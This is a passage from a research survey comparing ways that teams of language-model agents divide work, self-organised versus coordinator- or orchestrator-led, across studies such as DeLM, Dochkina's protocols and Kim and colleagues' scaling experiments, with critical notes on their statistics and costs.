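The experiments in the previous section show that language models can settle on teams, but not whether those teams do better work than teams a coordinator would pick. Two studies from 2026 come closer to answering that question. In both, the agents are copies of one model without fixed skills, so forming a team mostly means deciding who does what and who stays out.

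### How a coordinator picks a team

Chen, Su and colleagues (2023), in *AgentVerse*, built an early coordinator of this kind, which they call the recruiter. It works in rounds:

1. The recruiter reads the goal and writes a description of each expert it thinks the task needs.
2. Each description becomes the prompt for a copy of the language model, and these copies are the team.
3. The team decides what to do, either as equals or with one member proposing and the others reviewing, and then does it.
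4. An evaluator, which can be a person or another agent, compares the result with the goal. If the result falls short, the recruiter gets the feedback and can change the team.

In the five-agent example, A has to find an agent that can already check programs. The recruiter only has to describe one, so the agent descriptions in every team cover the task, but a description gives the model no new knowledge or tools.

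On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-4 solved 83.5% alone and 89.0% as an AgentVerse team. With the recruiter and evaluator but only one expert, it solved 87.2%, so about two thirds of the gain came without teamwork. The recruiter's and evaluator's contributions weren't tested separately. On ten harder tasks that each needed at least two tools, the team completed nine and a single agent completed three.

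Coordinators can also choose badly. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of language models as coordinators, lists common mistakes such as giving helpers vague roles ("help me think") and creating several helpers with overlapping responsibilities. By the same criteria, a good coordinator matches each helper's model to its job and can justify the number of helpers by the structure of the task.

### An early attempt at self-assembly

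In *Internet of Agents* (Chen, You and colleagues, 2024), agents assemble their own teams from a directory on a central server, where each agent registers a description of what it can do. An agent that receives a task searches the server for the skills it needs and opens a group chat with the agents it picks. A member that needs help with its part can open a smaller chat with its own recruits, much like a subcontracting agent in the Contract Net.

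The invited agents can't decline to join, so the agent that receives the task is a temporary initiator. The server is also a permanent centre for finding agents and passing messages, although it doesn't pick the teams.

In a test of how well agents recruit, GPT-4 generated 625 tasks and 1,500 agent profiles, with the suitable profiles marked for each task. The initiator found the marked agents 41.4% of the time, or 64.9% if one of the ten most similar agents also counts. For smaller chats, the rates were 59.7% and 81.8%. The exact-match figure may understate how well agents recruit, because an unmarked agent with nearly the same profile might do just as well. The agents existed only as descriptions, so the test doesn't measure how the teams would have performed.

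In a test with working agents, the system correctly answered 40.0% of 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. AutoGen, an earlier framework, answered 39.4%, or one question fewer. The network had only four agents, each with a different tool, so there was little choice in forming a team.

### Four ways to divide the roles

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compares letting a coordinator assign roles with three ways of letting agents choose their own. The comparison is part of a study with more than 25,000 runs. The four procedures, which Dochkina calls protocols, differ mainly in what an agent knows when its role is settled:

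| Protocol | What the agent has to go on | Model calls for N agents | Pilot score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | a role from one agent that has analysed the task | N + 1 | 0.640 |
| Sequential | the finished work of every agent before it | N | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | what the other agents say they intend to do | 2N | 0.510 |
| Shared | the roles that agents took on earlier tasks | N | 0.503 |

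Under Coordinator, all the other agents work at the same time once they have their roles. Under Sequential, the agents take turns in a fixed order, and each one reads what the earlier agents produced before choosing a role or deciding to stay out. Under Broadcast, the agents announce their intentions in the first round and make their final decisions in the second. Under Shared, all the agents choose at once.

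The tasks had four levels of difficulty. A third-level (L3) task covers at least three fields and takes 10 to 20 interdependent steps, such as planning an organisation's move to a new security system. The hardest tasks (L4) add conflicting interests, for example between a chief executive and the legal department, and have no single correct answer.

A separate language model gave each solution 1 to 4 points each for accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for practical use. The score is the total divided by 16, so it runs from 0.25 to 1. In the pilot, which used eight copies of GPT-4.1-mini, Sequential's average score over L3 and L4 tasks was 13% higher than Coordinator's and 44% higher than Shared's.

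### Why choosing at the same time duplicates work

Suppose that agents A, B and E can each search, code or check, and that each picks one of these jobs at random without knowing what the others will choose. The chance that all three jobs get done is 6 in 27, or about 22%. With eight agents and eight jobs, the chance is about 0.2%, and on average nearly three jobs have no agent.

Copies of one model can do worse than agents choosing at random, since they tend to make the same choice. *Theory of Scene* (2026) calls this the symmetry trap. Broadcast doesn't necessarily solve it, because the agents may all announce one role and then all switch to another. In the pilot, Broadcast scored only 0.007 more than Shared and needed twice as many model calls.

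Sinishaw and colleagues' robots mostly avoided such clashes by all answering the same question. *Theory of Scene* applies a similar idea to a whole job. Each agent works out from the task how to divide the work, then takes the part that matches its publicly known role. Different models may divide the job differently, so this is less reliable for teams that mix models.

Taking turns is simpler because no agent has to predict what another will do. The second agent can see that the first has written the program, and the third can see that nobody has checked it.

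### The larger test

Dochkina then repeated the comparison between Sequential and Coordinator with 16 agents on L3 tasks, running 120 tasks with each of three models:

| Model | Sequential | Coordinator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.875 | 0.767 | +14.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.829 | 0.738 | +12.4% |
| GLM-5 | 0.800 | 0.713 | +12.2% |

DeepSeek and GLM-5 are open models from Chinese companies. With Claude, the gap is equivalent to averaging 3.5 points out of 4 on each criterion instead of about 3.1. The gap is similar across three models, so the result is unlikely to be specific to one of them.

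Sequential's score rose from 0.724 in the pilot to 0.875 in the larger test, but the model, team size and mix of tasks all changed at once. The rise therefore doesn't show that larger teams or better models did much better. Claude scored only 0.594 on L4 tasks, so its average over L3 and L4 would be about 0.73, almost the same as the pilot's. The larger test also left out Broadcast and Shared, so the 44% advantage over simultaneous choice was measured only with one small model and eight agents.

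### Agents that stay out

An agent that sees nothing useful left to do can abstain. In one experiment, 60 agents contributed nothing under each protocol. Under Coordinator, the coordinator left out all 60. Under Sequential, 38 of the 60 chose to withdraw. (A caption in the paper gives this as 38%, but 38 of 60 is 63%.) Abstention therefore didn't save more work than a coordinator would have, though it let agents decide for themselves after seeing what was already done.

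Abstention also limits waste in very large groups. With 256 agents, about 45% did nothing. Quality was about the same with 64 agents (0.964) as with 256 (0.967), but these were the easiest tasks, with three to five steps in a single field, so the scores had little room to rise.

### When a weaker model chooses for itself

In another experiment, eight agents either had fixed roles or chose their own. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 both scored 0.574 with fixed roles. When the agents chose their own roles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose to 0.594, while GLM-5 fell 9.6% to 0.519. Dochkina concludes that self-organisation helps only above a certain level of ability, and that weaker models need a rigid structure.

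The abilities Dochkina considers necessary include judging when to stay out. Claude abstained 8.6% of the time and GLM-5 only 0.8%. Dochkina says models below the threshold abstain too much and leave parts of the task undone, but GLM-5's low rate doesn't fit that explanation.

The threshold must also depend on the protocol, because GLM-5 did worse with free choice than with fixed roles but, in the larger test, did better choosing in turn than following a coordinator. A model that can't divide a job from scratch may be able to identify what is missing from work that others have finished. Three capable models and two kinds of freedom are too little evidence for a general rule about which models can choose for themselves.

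### What could explain Sequential's lead

Sequential differs from Coordinator in two ways. The agents choose their own roles, and they can read their predecessors' finished work. Under Coordinator, the agents work in parallel and can't build on one another's results. On L3 tasks, where later steps depend on earlier ones, access to earlier work could by itself produce much of the gap. If a coder can read the search results and a checker can read the program, the final answer should be better regardless of who assigned the roles.

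A fairer test would have a coordinator assign all the roles and then let the agents work in turn, each reading the work done so far. If that team matched Sequential, the benefit would come from working in turn. Dochkina doesn't test this, so the 14% is best read as the combined effect of choosing roles and building on finished work.

The order of turns also comes from outside the team. Later agents see more of the team's work, so the order could affect the result. It may not matter much who goes first if the agents are identical, but it would in the five-agent example, because E can't check a program before B has written it. Someone who knew the agents' skills would have to set the order, which is a small part of a coordinator's job.

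Taking turns is also slow. If every model call takes 30 seconds, 16 agents need 8 minutes under Sequential, and 256 need more than two hours. Coordinator needs about one minute in both cases, since all the agents work at once after the assignment. Dochkina suggests letting small groups work in parallel and then showing their results to the next group. Groups of four would cut the 16 turns to 4, but the members of each group would again choose at the same time and could duplicate one another's work.

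The tasks are synthetic, and a language model is the only judge. Such judges may score longer answers higher, and Dochkina plans to have people score a sample of 50 to 100 tasks. The same judge scored both protocols, and it was separate from the models being tested, which removes some sources of bias. But the tasks require things like plans and reviews, and nobody carried out the plans to see whether they worked.

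### Claiming work from a shared queue

Programming tasks are easier to judge, because tests show whether the program works. Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, used such tasks to evaluate DeLM (Decentralized Language Models), a system from Stanford that adds coordination to existing coding agents. Two or four agents start on the same task, each with its own copy of the files, and work at the same time. They coordinate through two shared records:

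- The shared context is a log that agents add to but never edit. An agent can record a finding, an approach that failed or a summary of finished work, and can attach files for the others to copy.
- The task queue lists pieces of work as open, claimed or done, and shows who has claimed what. The first agent to claim an item gets it, and no agent may hold more than one unfinished claim.

The first agent fills the queue at the start. It reserves a piece of work for itself and lists other pieces for its peers, or explains why it can't yet split the task. If it stops before doing this, the next running agent takes over. After this opening step, any agent can add or claim work, so the first agent starts the division of labour but has no authority over the others later.

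Agents can avoid duplicating work without a coordinator by claiming tasks in a shared context. In one example, four agents were designing an optical device, and agents 1 and 3 both began adjusting the same widths and positions. Agent 1 saw in the shared context that agent 3 had claimed this work, so it stopped its own search and went back to improving the device's material pattern.

Agents can also learn from each other's failures. In a bug fix that several agents worked on, one found that changing the obvious piece of code had no effect and recorded this. Another then looked elsewhere and found the cause. Agents working separately might each have tried the obvious change first.

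Mao and Mirhoseini (2026) first announced DeLM in June with a "shared verified context", to which agents added only verified results. In the current version, an agent can share a result as soon as it is usable, without new checks. Each agent checks its own complete solution against the original task. If it finds a fault in another agent's work, it adds a warning to the log, and any agent can add a correction. Sharing results before new checks gets them to other agents sooner but gives errors more chance to spread.

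### DeLM against single agents and coordinators

Mao and colleagues compared DeLM with three kinds of system: coding agents working alone, the same coding agents with helpers, and AOrchestra, in which an orchestrator creates specialised helpers as it needs them. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs and feature requests from open-source software, every system used Gemini 3 Flash:

| System | Tasks solved | Time | Cost per task | Cost per submission |
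|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, alone | 49.3% | 129 s | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| mini-SWE-agent, alone | 54.7% | 92 s | $0.26 | $0.26 |
| AOrchestra | 55.3% | 90 s | $0.24 | $0.24 |
| DeLM, two agents | 63.7% | 72 s | $0.24 | $0.12 |
| DeLM, four agents | 66.1% | 61 s | $0.47 | $0.12 |

DeLM with four agents solved 10.8 percentage points more of the tasks than AOrchestra, well above the variation of about two points between runs. The June announcement reported a gain of up to 10.5 points and said that DeLM cut the cost per task by about half. In the current figures, DeLM halves the cost per submission, not the cost per task. Every DeLM agent submits a complete solution, so two agents produce two solutions for the price of one from AOrchestra. A user who needs only one solution pays as much for two DeLM agents as for AOrchestra, and about twice as much for four, but gets a more accurate solution.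 The percentages are averages over all submissions, so picking one at random gives that accuracy on average, and picking well would give more.

Claude Code's $1.00 isn't typical, because with Gemini it couldn't reuse text that the model had already processed.

The researchers also tested newer models on longer tasks. In Terminal-Bench, agents do technical work in a live computer terminal, and DeepSWE has long software-engineering tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. "With helpers" means the coding agent (Codex for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Code for Claude Opus 5.5) could create and direct subagents.

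| Tasks and model | Alone | With helpers | AOrchestra | DeLM, two agents | DeLM, four agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, GPT-6 Astra | 71.7 | 71.7 | 70.0 | 85.0 | 81.7 |
| Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 93.3 | 89.2 |
| DeepSWE, GPT-6 Astra | 88.3 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 98.3 | 90.0 |
| DeepSWE, Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.7 | 50.0 | 73.3 | 88.3 | 90.8 |

DeLM with two agents did best in three of the four rows and was faster than a single agent in all four. Four agents were faster still but usually less accurate than two. Mao and colleagues explain that with four agents, each one builds less of its solution itself, so a fault in one shared part can end up in several submissions.

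Each row covers only ten tasks, and accuracy varied by up to 13 points between runs. The researchers chose tasks that took Codex at least 10 or 15 minutes, because coordination has little time to help on shorter ones. The results therefore apply to long tasks.

The low score of 50.0% for Claude Code with helpers also has a technical cause. Many of its failed runs ended with no solution or ran out of time, often because the main agent held back its final work while it waited for helpers. The software stopped some of those helpers after ten minutes of waiting. Waiting for helpers is a weakness of this kind of coordinator, but a longer time limit might have prevented some of the failures.

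On ProgramBench, agents have two hours to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Mao and colleagues tried two programs with Claude Opus 5.5. For one, a single agent passed 34.3% of the tests, two DeLM agents passed 41.1%, and four passed 53.3%. For the other, the figures were 30.1%, 38.3% and 50.0%. This shows that DeLM can make more progress with more agents, but the test didn't compare it with a coordinator.

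### Questions about long documents

DeLM was also tested on 125 questions from the benchmark LongBench-v2 that require combining evidence from several long documents. It beat the best alternative with all four models tested, by 3.6 to 5.7 percentage points. With GPT-5.4, it scored 60.1%, compared with 54.4% for Claude Code.

These averages give each of five subject areas the same weight, although finance has 15 questions and academic writing has 50. If every question counts equally, DeLM's lead with GPT-5.4 shrinks from 5.7 points to about 3.4. DeLM still leads with all four models, by about 3.4 to 4.8 points.

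None of the alternatives in this test was a team under a coordinator, but a separate comparison used Recursive Language Models (RLM), which come closer to one. In RLM, a main process writes code to search the documents, sends parts of the work to other model calls and combines their answers. Using GPT-5, DeLM scored 57.9% on the LongBench-v2 questions and RLM scored 55.8%. RLM scored higher on OOLONG, by 56.0% to 53.3%. OOLONG involves a lot of exact counting and filtering, and notes in ordinary language are a poor way to keep an exact count, with or without a coordinator. A system that combined the two did best on both benchmarks, with 60.3% on LongBench-v2 and 64.0% on OOLONG.

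### Which parts of DeLM matter

Mao and colleagues also removed parts of DeLM to see which ones helped. They ran two agents on the Terminal-Bench tasks and measured speed relative to one agent working alone:

| Version of DeLM | Speed with GPT-6 Astra | Speed with Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.54 | 2.02 |
| Agents share results only after finishing a piece of work | 0.98 | 0.93 |
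| Agents can't see who is doing what | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Direct messages replace the shared context | 1.09 | 1.03 |

Removing any one of these features made two agents about as fast as one, or slower. Hiding which agent was doing what had the largest effect, because agents took on overlapping work and noticed only after both had spent time on it.

However, no removal lowered accuracy by more than 3.3 points, while the complete system beat a single agent by 13.3 points with GPT-6 Astra and 11.7 with Claude. The features may compensate for one another, so that removing only one does little harm. The extra accuracy could also come partly from the instructions. DeLM's prompt includes instructions on how to design fast programs, how to derive checks from the original task and when to submit. The coding agents in the comparison got only the task, plus one sentence about using helpers where these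 were available. Mao and colleagues say that the systems differ only in how the agents coordinate, but giving a single agent the same advice on design and checking would better test the effect of coordination.

### Changing the teams and nothing else

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) isolates the choice of teams more cleanly. Nine agents run machine-learning experiments and share a record of every result, including failures. They first discuss which directions look promising and form a team around each. The last agent to speak writes the list of teams, and the others adopt it. When a team stops making progress, typically after ten experiments without an improvement, the agents reopen the discussion and can merge, split or create teams if the affected teams agree.

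For comparison, Gao and colleagues fixed the teams in advance and kept the agents, the shared record and the number of experiments the same. One task was to improve the training of a small language model. The score measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. It started at 0.998.

| Teams | Final score |
|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 0.9833 |
| Formed by the agents, then fixed | 0.9806 |
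| Formed and changed by the agents | 0.9777 |

Agents in teams fixed in advance achieved about 72% of the full system's improvement. Letting the agents form the first teams closed about half of the remaining gap, and letting them change teams later closed the rest. The agents that could reorganise also did better on the three biomedical tasks in the same comparison.

These scores come from experiments, so they are more reliable than a language model's opinion. But the paper gives only one score for each version of the language-model task, and the differences are small, so it would take repeated runs to rule out luck. The fixed teams also followed a single plan made in advance. The comparison doesn't include a coordinator that reads the results and keeps reassigning agents, which would be a stronger baseline.

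### Seeing what others have done

In Sequential and DeLM, but not in Broadcast or Shared, agents can see what others have finished on the current task. The next agent can use this finished work to determine what the task still needs. Finished work doesn't go out of date like a role from an earlier task, and it can't change like an announced intention.

When agents work at the same time, seeing only finished work doesn't stop two of them from doing the same job, so DeLM also shows claims. Unlike an intention in Broadcast, a claim is exclusive, and once one agent holds it, the others have to pick something else. In the five-agent example, D could see that B had claimed the coding and would look for other work or stay out. E could begin testing as soon as B shared a version that ran.

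A coordinator could have the same information as the agents if it read all the finished work before assigning each new piece. AOrchestra comes closest to this, since it doesn't run its helpers in parallel and can reuse earlier results. It scored lower than DeLM in every coding test that included both, though with different instructions and only one submission per task. These studies give good reason to let agents see one another's progress, but weaker reason to think that the agents must choose for themselves instead of leaving the choice to a well-informed coordinator.

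## Working as peers or under an orchestrator once the team is fixed

No matter who picks a team, its members need a way to divide the work and settle on an answer. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of doing this. In its "decentralised" systems, three agents debate and can all message each other. The researchers fixed these groups in advance, so the study compares how well peers and an orchestrator direct the work, but doesn't test whether agents choose good teammates.

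Kim and colleagues gave the same tasks, prompts and tools to five arrangements:

| Arrangement | How the agents work | Average turns per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 7.2 |
| Independent | Three agents work alone, and a last step joins their answers without comparing them | 11.4 |
| Orchestrator | An orchestrator directs three agents for up to five rounds and checks their results | 27.7 |
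| Peers | Three agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer together | 26.1 |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs the agents, which can also message each other | 44.3 |

They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations.

Kim and colleagues also tried to give every arrangement the same amount of computing, and report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. Under a fixed budget, more turns leave fewer tokens for each turn, about 670 for a single agent and 170 under an orchestrator. But the budgets probably weren't equal. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while three peers could take 27 between them and three agents under an orchestrator could take 45. The single agents also solved about three times as many tasks per token as the teams, with nearly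 the same success rate, which implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens. If so, the teams that did worse than a single agent did so despite using more computing.

### Scores on six kinds of work

The table shows the share of tasks solved, averaged over the models. The figures in brackets are relative changes from the single agent's score, so a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% appears as +80.8%.

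| Benchmark | Single agent | Orchestrator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | 63.1% (+80.8%) | 60.9% (+74.5%) |
| Web browsing (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | 31.9% (+0.2%) | 34.7% (+9.2%) |
| Workplace tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | 62.1% (−1.2%) | 66.4% (+5.6%) |
| Crafting plans in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% (−50.3%) | 33.2% (−41.5%) |
| Software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 50.6% (−3.1%) | 49.4% (−5.4%) |
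| Terminal tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 27.8% (−19.2%) | 32.2% (−6.5%) |

Peers did better than the orchestrator on four benchmarks and worse on two, by at most about five percentage points. Teams differed from a single agent by as much as 28 points, sometimes doing better and sometimes worse. On these tasks, the choice between peers and an orchestrator mattered much less than whether to use a team.

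The financial tasks were easy to split among agents. In one example, an agent read regulatory news, another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent searched one source after another, and its search was too narrow and shallow.

The Minecraft tasks can't be usefully divided among agents. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the diorite to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. The orchestrator assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. The recipe took only one lookup and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two agents only added messages.

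The coding results are close to ties. On each benchmark, nine models tried 20 tasks each under every arrangement, or 180 attempts per arrangement. On SWE-bench Verified, single agents solved 94, orchestrated teams 91 and peers 89. On Terminal-Bench, single agents solved 62, orchestrated teams 50 and peers 58. Individual models varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved nine of the 20 Terminal-Bench tasks alone and two under an orchestrator, while GPT-5 solved six alone and nine under an orchestrator. With 20 tasks, each model's score has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

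A second run might also give different results. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared four systems of one to seven agents on terminal tasks. Of the tasks that at least one system solved, fewer than half were solved consistently from run to run. Accuracy was highest with an intermediate number of agents, and adding agents helped only if the underlying model was good enough.

### What a turn costs

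Kim and colleagues measure overhead as the extra turns a team takes, as a percentage of the turns a single agent takes. The team with an orchestrator took 27.7 turns and the single agent took 7.2, an overhead of 285%. The overhead was 263% for the peers and 515% for the hybrid, which did slightly worse on average than the other two.

Peer teams and orchestrated teams use about the same resources here partly because the teams are small. In each round, three peers each read two messages, for a total of six. An orchestrator with three agents also handles six, reading three reports and sending three instructions. With ten agents, the peers would read 90 messages per round, while the orchestrated team would need only 20.

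Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the turn counts, and it predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten, a long extrapolation from teams of at most four. The curve depends only on team size, but turn counts also varied with how the agents worked together: three independent agents took 11.4 turns and three peers took 26.1. In a direct test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while peers running on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

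Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, also find that each agent has to read more as the group grows. Their system, ScaleMAS, coordinates agents through a shared medium instead of messages or a coordinator. With the same computing power, it did better than all-to-all debate, DeLM and the orchestrated system AOrchestra, and it kept improving up to 128 agents.

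Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported in a 2025 post that its research system, in which a lead agent directs several others, used 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Kim and colleagues cite this figure but don't say what the comparison is with. Anthropic also reported that a single agent used about four times as many tokens as a chat, so the team used a little under four times as many as a single agent. That is close to the 3.8 times as many turns that Kim and colleagues' orchestrated teams took.

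### Errors along the way and wrong answers at the end

Kim and colleagues' most striking figures are for error amplification. The trace-level version estimates, from the record of each run, how much extra work coordination failures cause. The task-level version is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Kim and colleagues put it at about 1.1 to 1.3, but their average success rates give slightly lower values:

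| Arrangement | Trace-level amplification | Average success | Task-level ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Orchestrator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Peers | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |

The ratio of 17.2 can't mean that independent agents fail 17 times as many tasks as single agents. Single agents already fail 53% of tasks, so even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.9 times as many.

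The two measures also count different things. Suppose E finds a fault in B's program, B rewrites it twice, and the third version works. The extra work raises the trace-level figure even though the task succeeds. The other measure counts a run with ten unfixed mistakes as only one failed task.

An orchestrator does seem to catch more errors than peers do. Kim and colleagues counted four types:

| Type of error | Orchestrator | Peers | Independent |
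|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 9.1% | 11.5% | 16.8% |
| Accumulated calculation errors | 18.3% | 18.3% | 23.2% |
| Leaving out information established earlier | 8.3% | 11.2% | 24.1% |
| Misunderstandings and conflicts between agents | 1.8% | 3.2% | 0% |

Both arrangements make agents check each other's work, and both do much better than agents that never communicate. The orchestrator's advantage over peers is one to three points, too small to show up reliably in the final scores.

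The amplification figures also do little to explain which systems succeed. In Kim and colleagues' regression, trace-level amplification on its own had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.66). The study gives each arrangement a single value for amplification, overhead, message frequency, overlap, efficiency and number of agents, and uses those values for every model and benchmark. With only five arrangements, no regression can separate the effects of these six quantities.

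### Whether the orchestrator should be the strongest model

In a smaller experiment on web browsing, Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models. A weak orchestrator directing strong agents beat a strong orchestrator directing weak agents with all three companies' models, by 42% to 37% in Claude's case. This suggests that the strength of the agents doing the searching matters more than the strength of the orchestrator, at least for this kind of task.

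Seven orchestrated teams of mixed models scored an average of 12.6 points lower than teams using only the stronger model, while six mixed groups of peers scored 2 points higher. The baselines are uncertain because Kim and colleagues give the score of an orchestrated team using only the stronger Claude model as 32% in one place and 43% in another. Each figure also comes from one benchmark, so the results only weakly support mixing models among peers.

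### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues' best-known result is a rule of thumb that a team is worth trying if a single agent solves fewer than about 45% of the tasks, and usually not otherwise. The rule comes from their regression, in which adding agents has a small positive effect (0.040) that shrinks as the single agent's success rate rises (−0.236). The two terms cancel when the single agent's success rate is 0.040/0.236 = 0.17 standard deviations above average, or about 45%.

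The threshold is imprecise. The 0.040 could plausibly be anything from −0.074 to 0.155, and that uncertainty alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below average to 0.66 above. The −0.236 is also uncertain, because it could be due to chance (p = 0.105) once Kim and colleagues account for the fact that results on the same benchmark tend to be similar. The journal version of the paper, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), calls the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

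The regression as a whole explains only about 37% of the variation in configurations it hasn't seen, and a simpler version that uses only the model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents explains 36%. Kim and colleagues report that the regression picks the best arrangement for 87% of unseen configurations. But when they applied it to three newer models, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid would do best with each. Peers did best with Gemini 3 Pro, an orchestrator did best with Gemini 3 Flash, and the two tied with GPT-5.2.

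Yang and Shi (2026) point out in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* that part of the pattern comes from luck in the single-agent runs. A lucky run raises the single agent's score and lowers the team's apparent gain. They prove that such luck makes gains appear to shrink with ability even when ability has no effect on them. GPT-5 nano solved one of the 20 SWE-bench tasks alone and seven in either kind of team, and part of that gain could be due to bad luck in the solo run.

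Yang and Shi also examined Kim and colleagues' test of the rule on the two coding benchmarks. For 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the rule correctly predicted whether the best of the four team arrangements would beat a single agent. In Yang and Shi's simulations with 20 tasks per combination, a result that good came up only 4% of the time, even when ability did reduce the gain. Kim and colleagues' result was therefore probably partly luck, unless the real effect is much stronger than Yang and Shi assumed.

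The strongest models the rule is based on are GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models have overtaken all of them. If the rule still held, a single agent would now be the better choice for many tasks that once favoured a team. The DeLM results in the previous section don't fit the rule, because two DeLM agents beat single agents that were already well above the threshold, though on only a few tasks. But Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together on coding did worse than one. How the agents share their work may well matter more than a single agent's score.

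### An orchestrator between a customer and a database

Yang and Shi also tested the rule on customer service, where the customer supplies information during the task. They used τ²-bench, in which a language model plays a customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. The single agent talked to the customer and used the company's tools. In the team, the orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent used the tools, and a third advised on company policy.

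The experiment compares an orchestrated team only with a single agent. It doesn't include a team of peers, because only one agent can sensibly hold the conversation with the customer.

Thirteen combinations of model and company met the main technical checks. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 and tied in one. Across all 13, single agents succeeded in 1,362 of 1,950 conversations and teams in 768. In two combinations the single agent scored clearly below 45%, so the rule predicted that a team would help, but the teams scored 13 and 22 points lower.

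Much of the loss came from running out of tokens. The team's limit was four times what a single agent used in a fairly long conversation, and the team reached it in a third of its conversations. When Yang and Shi removed the limit for the three combinations where the single agent scored lowest, the team at best tied the single agent, and in one of those ties it used 5.5 times as many tokens.

Yang and Shi acknowledge that the team was also poorly designed. The orchestrator couldn't see the definitions of the tools that it told the second agent to use. Of the orchestrator's orders to change data, the second agent carried out only a quarter exactly as given, and 13% named a tool that didn't exist. Showing the orchestrator the definitions raised the share carried out exactly to 72% in a trial of 15 conversations, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment with this fix.

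To separate the effects of planning and dividing the work, they gave a single agent the same planning steps and token limit as the team. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite serving phone customers, this agent succeeded 36% of the time, against 34% for an ordinary single agent and 12% for the team. Extra planning therefore didn't cause the team's loss. The cause was either dividing the work or the missing tool definitions, which the single agent with planning steps could see.

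There is also reason to expect dividing the work to go badly here, because a customer reveals information a little at a time and an orchestrator can't split the task in advance as it could with the financial reports. The result also depends on which model plays the customer. When Yang and Shi switched the simulated customer from GPT-5.2 to GPT-4.1, the one tie became a 10-point win for the team.

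### Peers that can't see the whole task

Kim and colleagues' peers could tell one another everything. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tool-RoCo*, tested robots that each saw only part of the scene. Two or three simulated robots had to put a cup and a mug on coasters, pack groceries or sort cubes. Four OpenAI models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5, controlled them in four ways:

- One model sees everything and chooses every robot's actions.
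- One model sees everything and also decides which robots are active.
- Each robot has its own model, and all of them are active from the start.
- Each robot has its own model, but only one is active at first, and it can activate or deactivate the others.

A central model needs a longer prompt because the prompt has to include every robot's situation and tools. Each robot has eight or nine tools, so a prompt for three robots lists 24 to 27, while a robot with its own model needs only its own list. Separate models don't necessarily save tokens overall, since their three prompts together list just as many tools and each repeats the task description.

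With one model in control, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 each completed all three tasks. When each robot had its own model and all were active, no model completed any task. When one robot had to recruit the others, GPT-5 completed the cup-and-mug and grocery-packing tasks but not the sorting task, and the other three models completed none of the tasks.

On the cup-and-mug task, GPT-5 named a valid tool 99% of the time when each robot had its own model, but only 21% of the actions could be carried out, compared with 76% under central control. An action can fail because an object is out of reach or because it conflicts with another robot's action, and a robot that sees only its own surroundings can't easily predict either. The poor results therefore reflect missing information as well as the lack of a central model. Zhang and colleagues ran only five attempts per task.

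In the two arrangements where agents could activate others, only 7.09% of tool calls activated or deactivated an agent, and 96.42% of those were activations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models rarely ask for help and don't let helpers go when they are no longer needed. The first conclusion doesn't follow from the percentage, because a robot has to activate each colleague only once. If it activates two colleagues and the three make 30 tool calls in total, activations are about 7% of the calls. The second conclusion is better supported, because agents that recruited others for themselves never deactivated anyone, and every active agent keeps using tokens.
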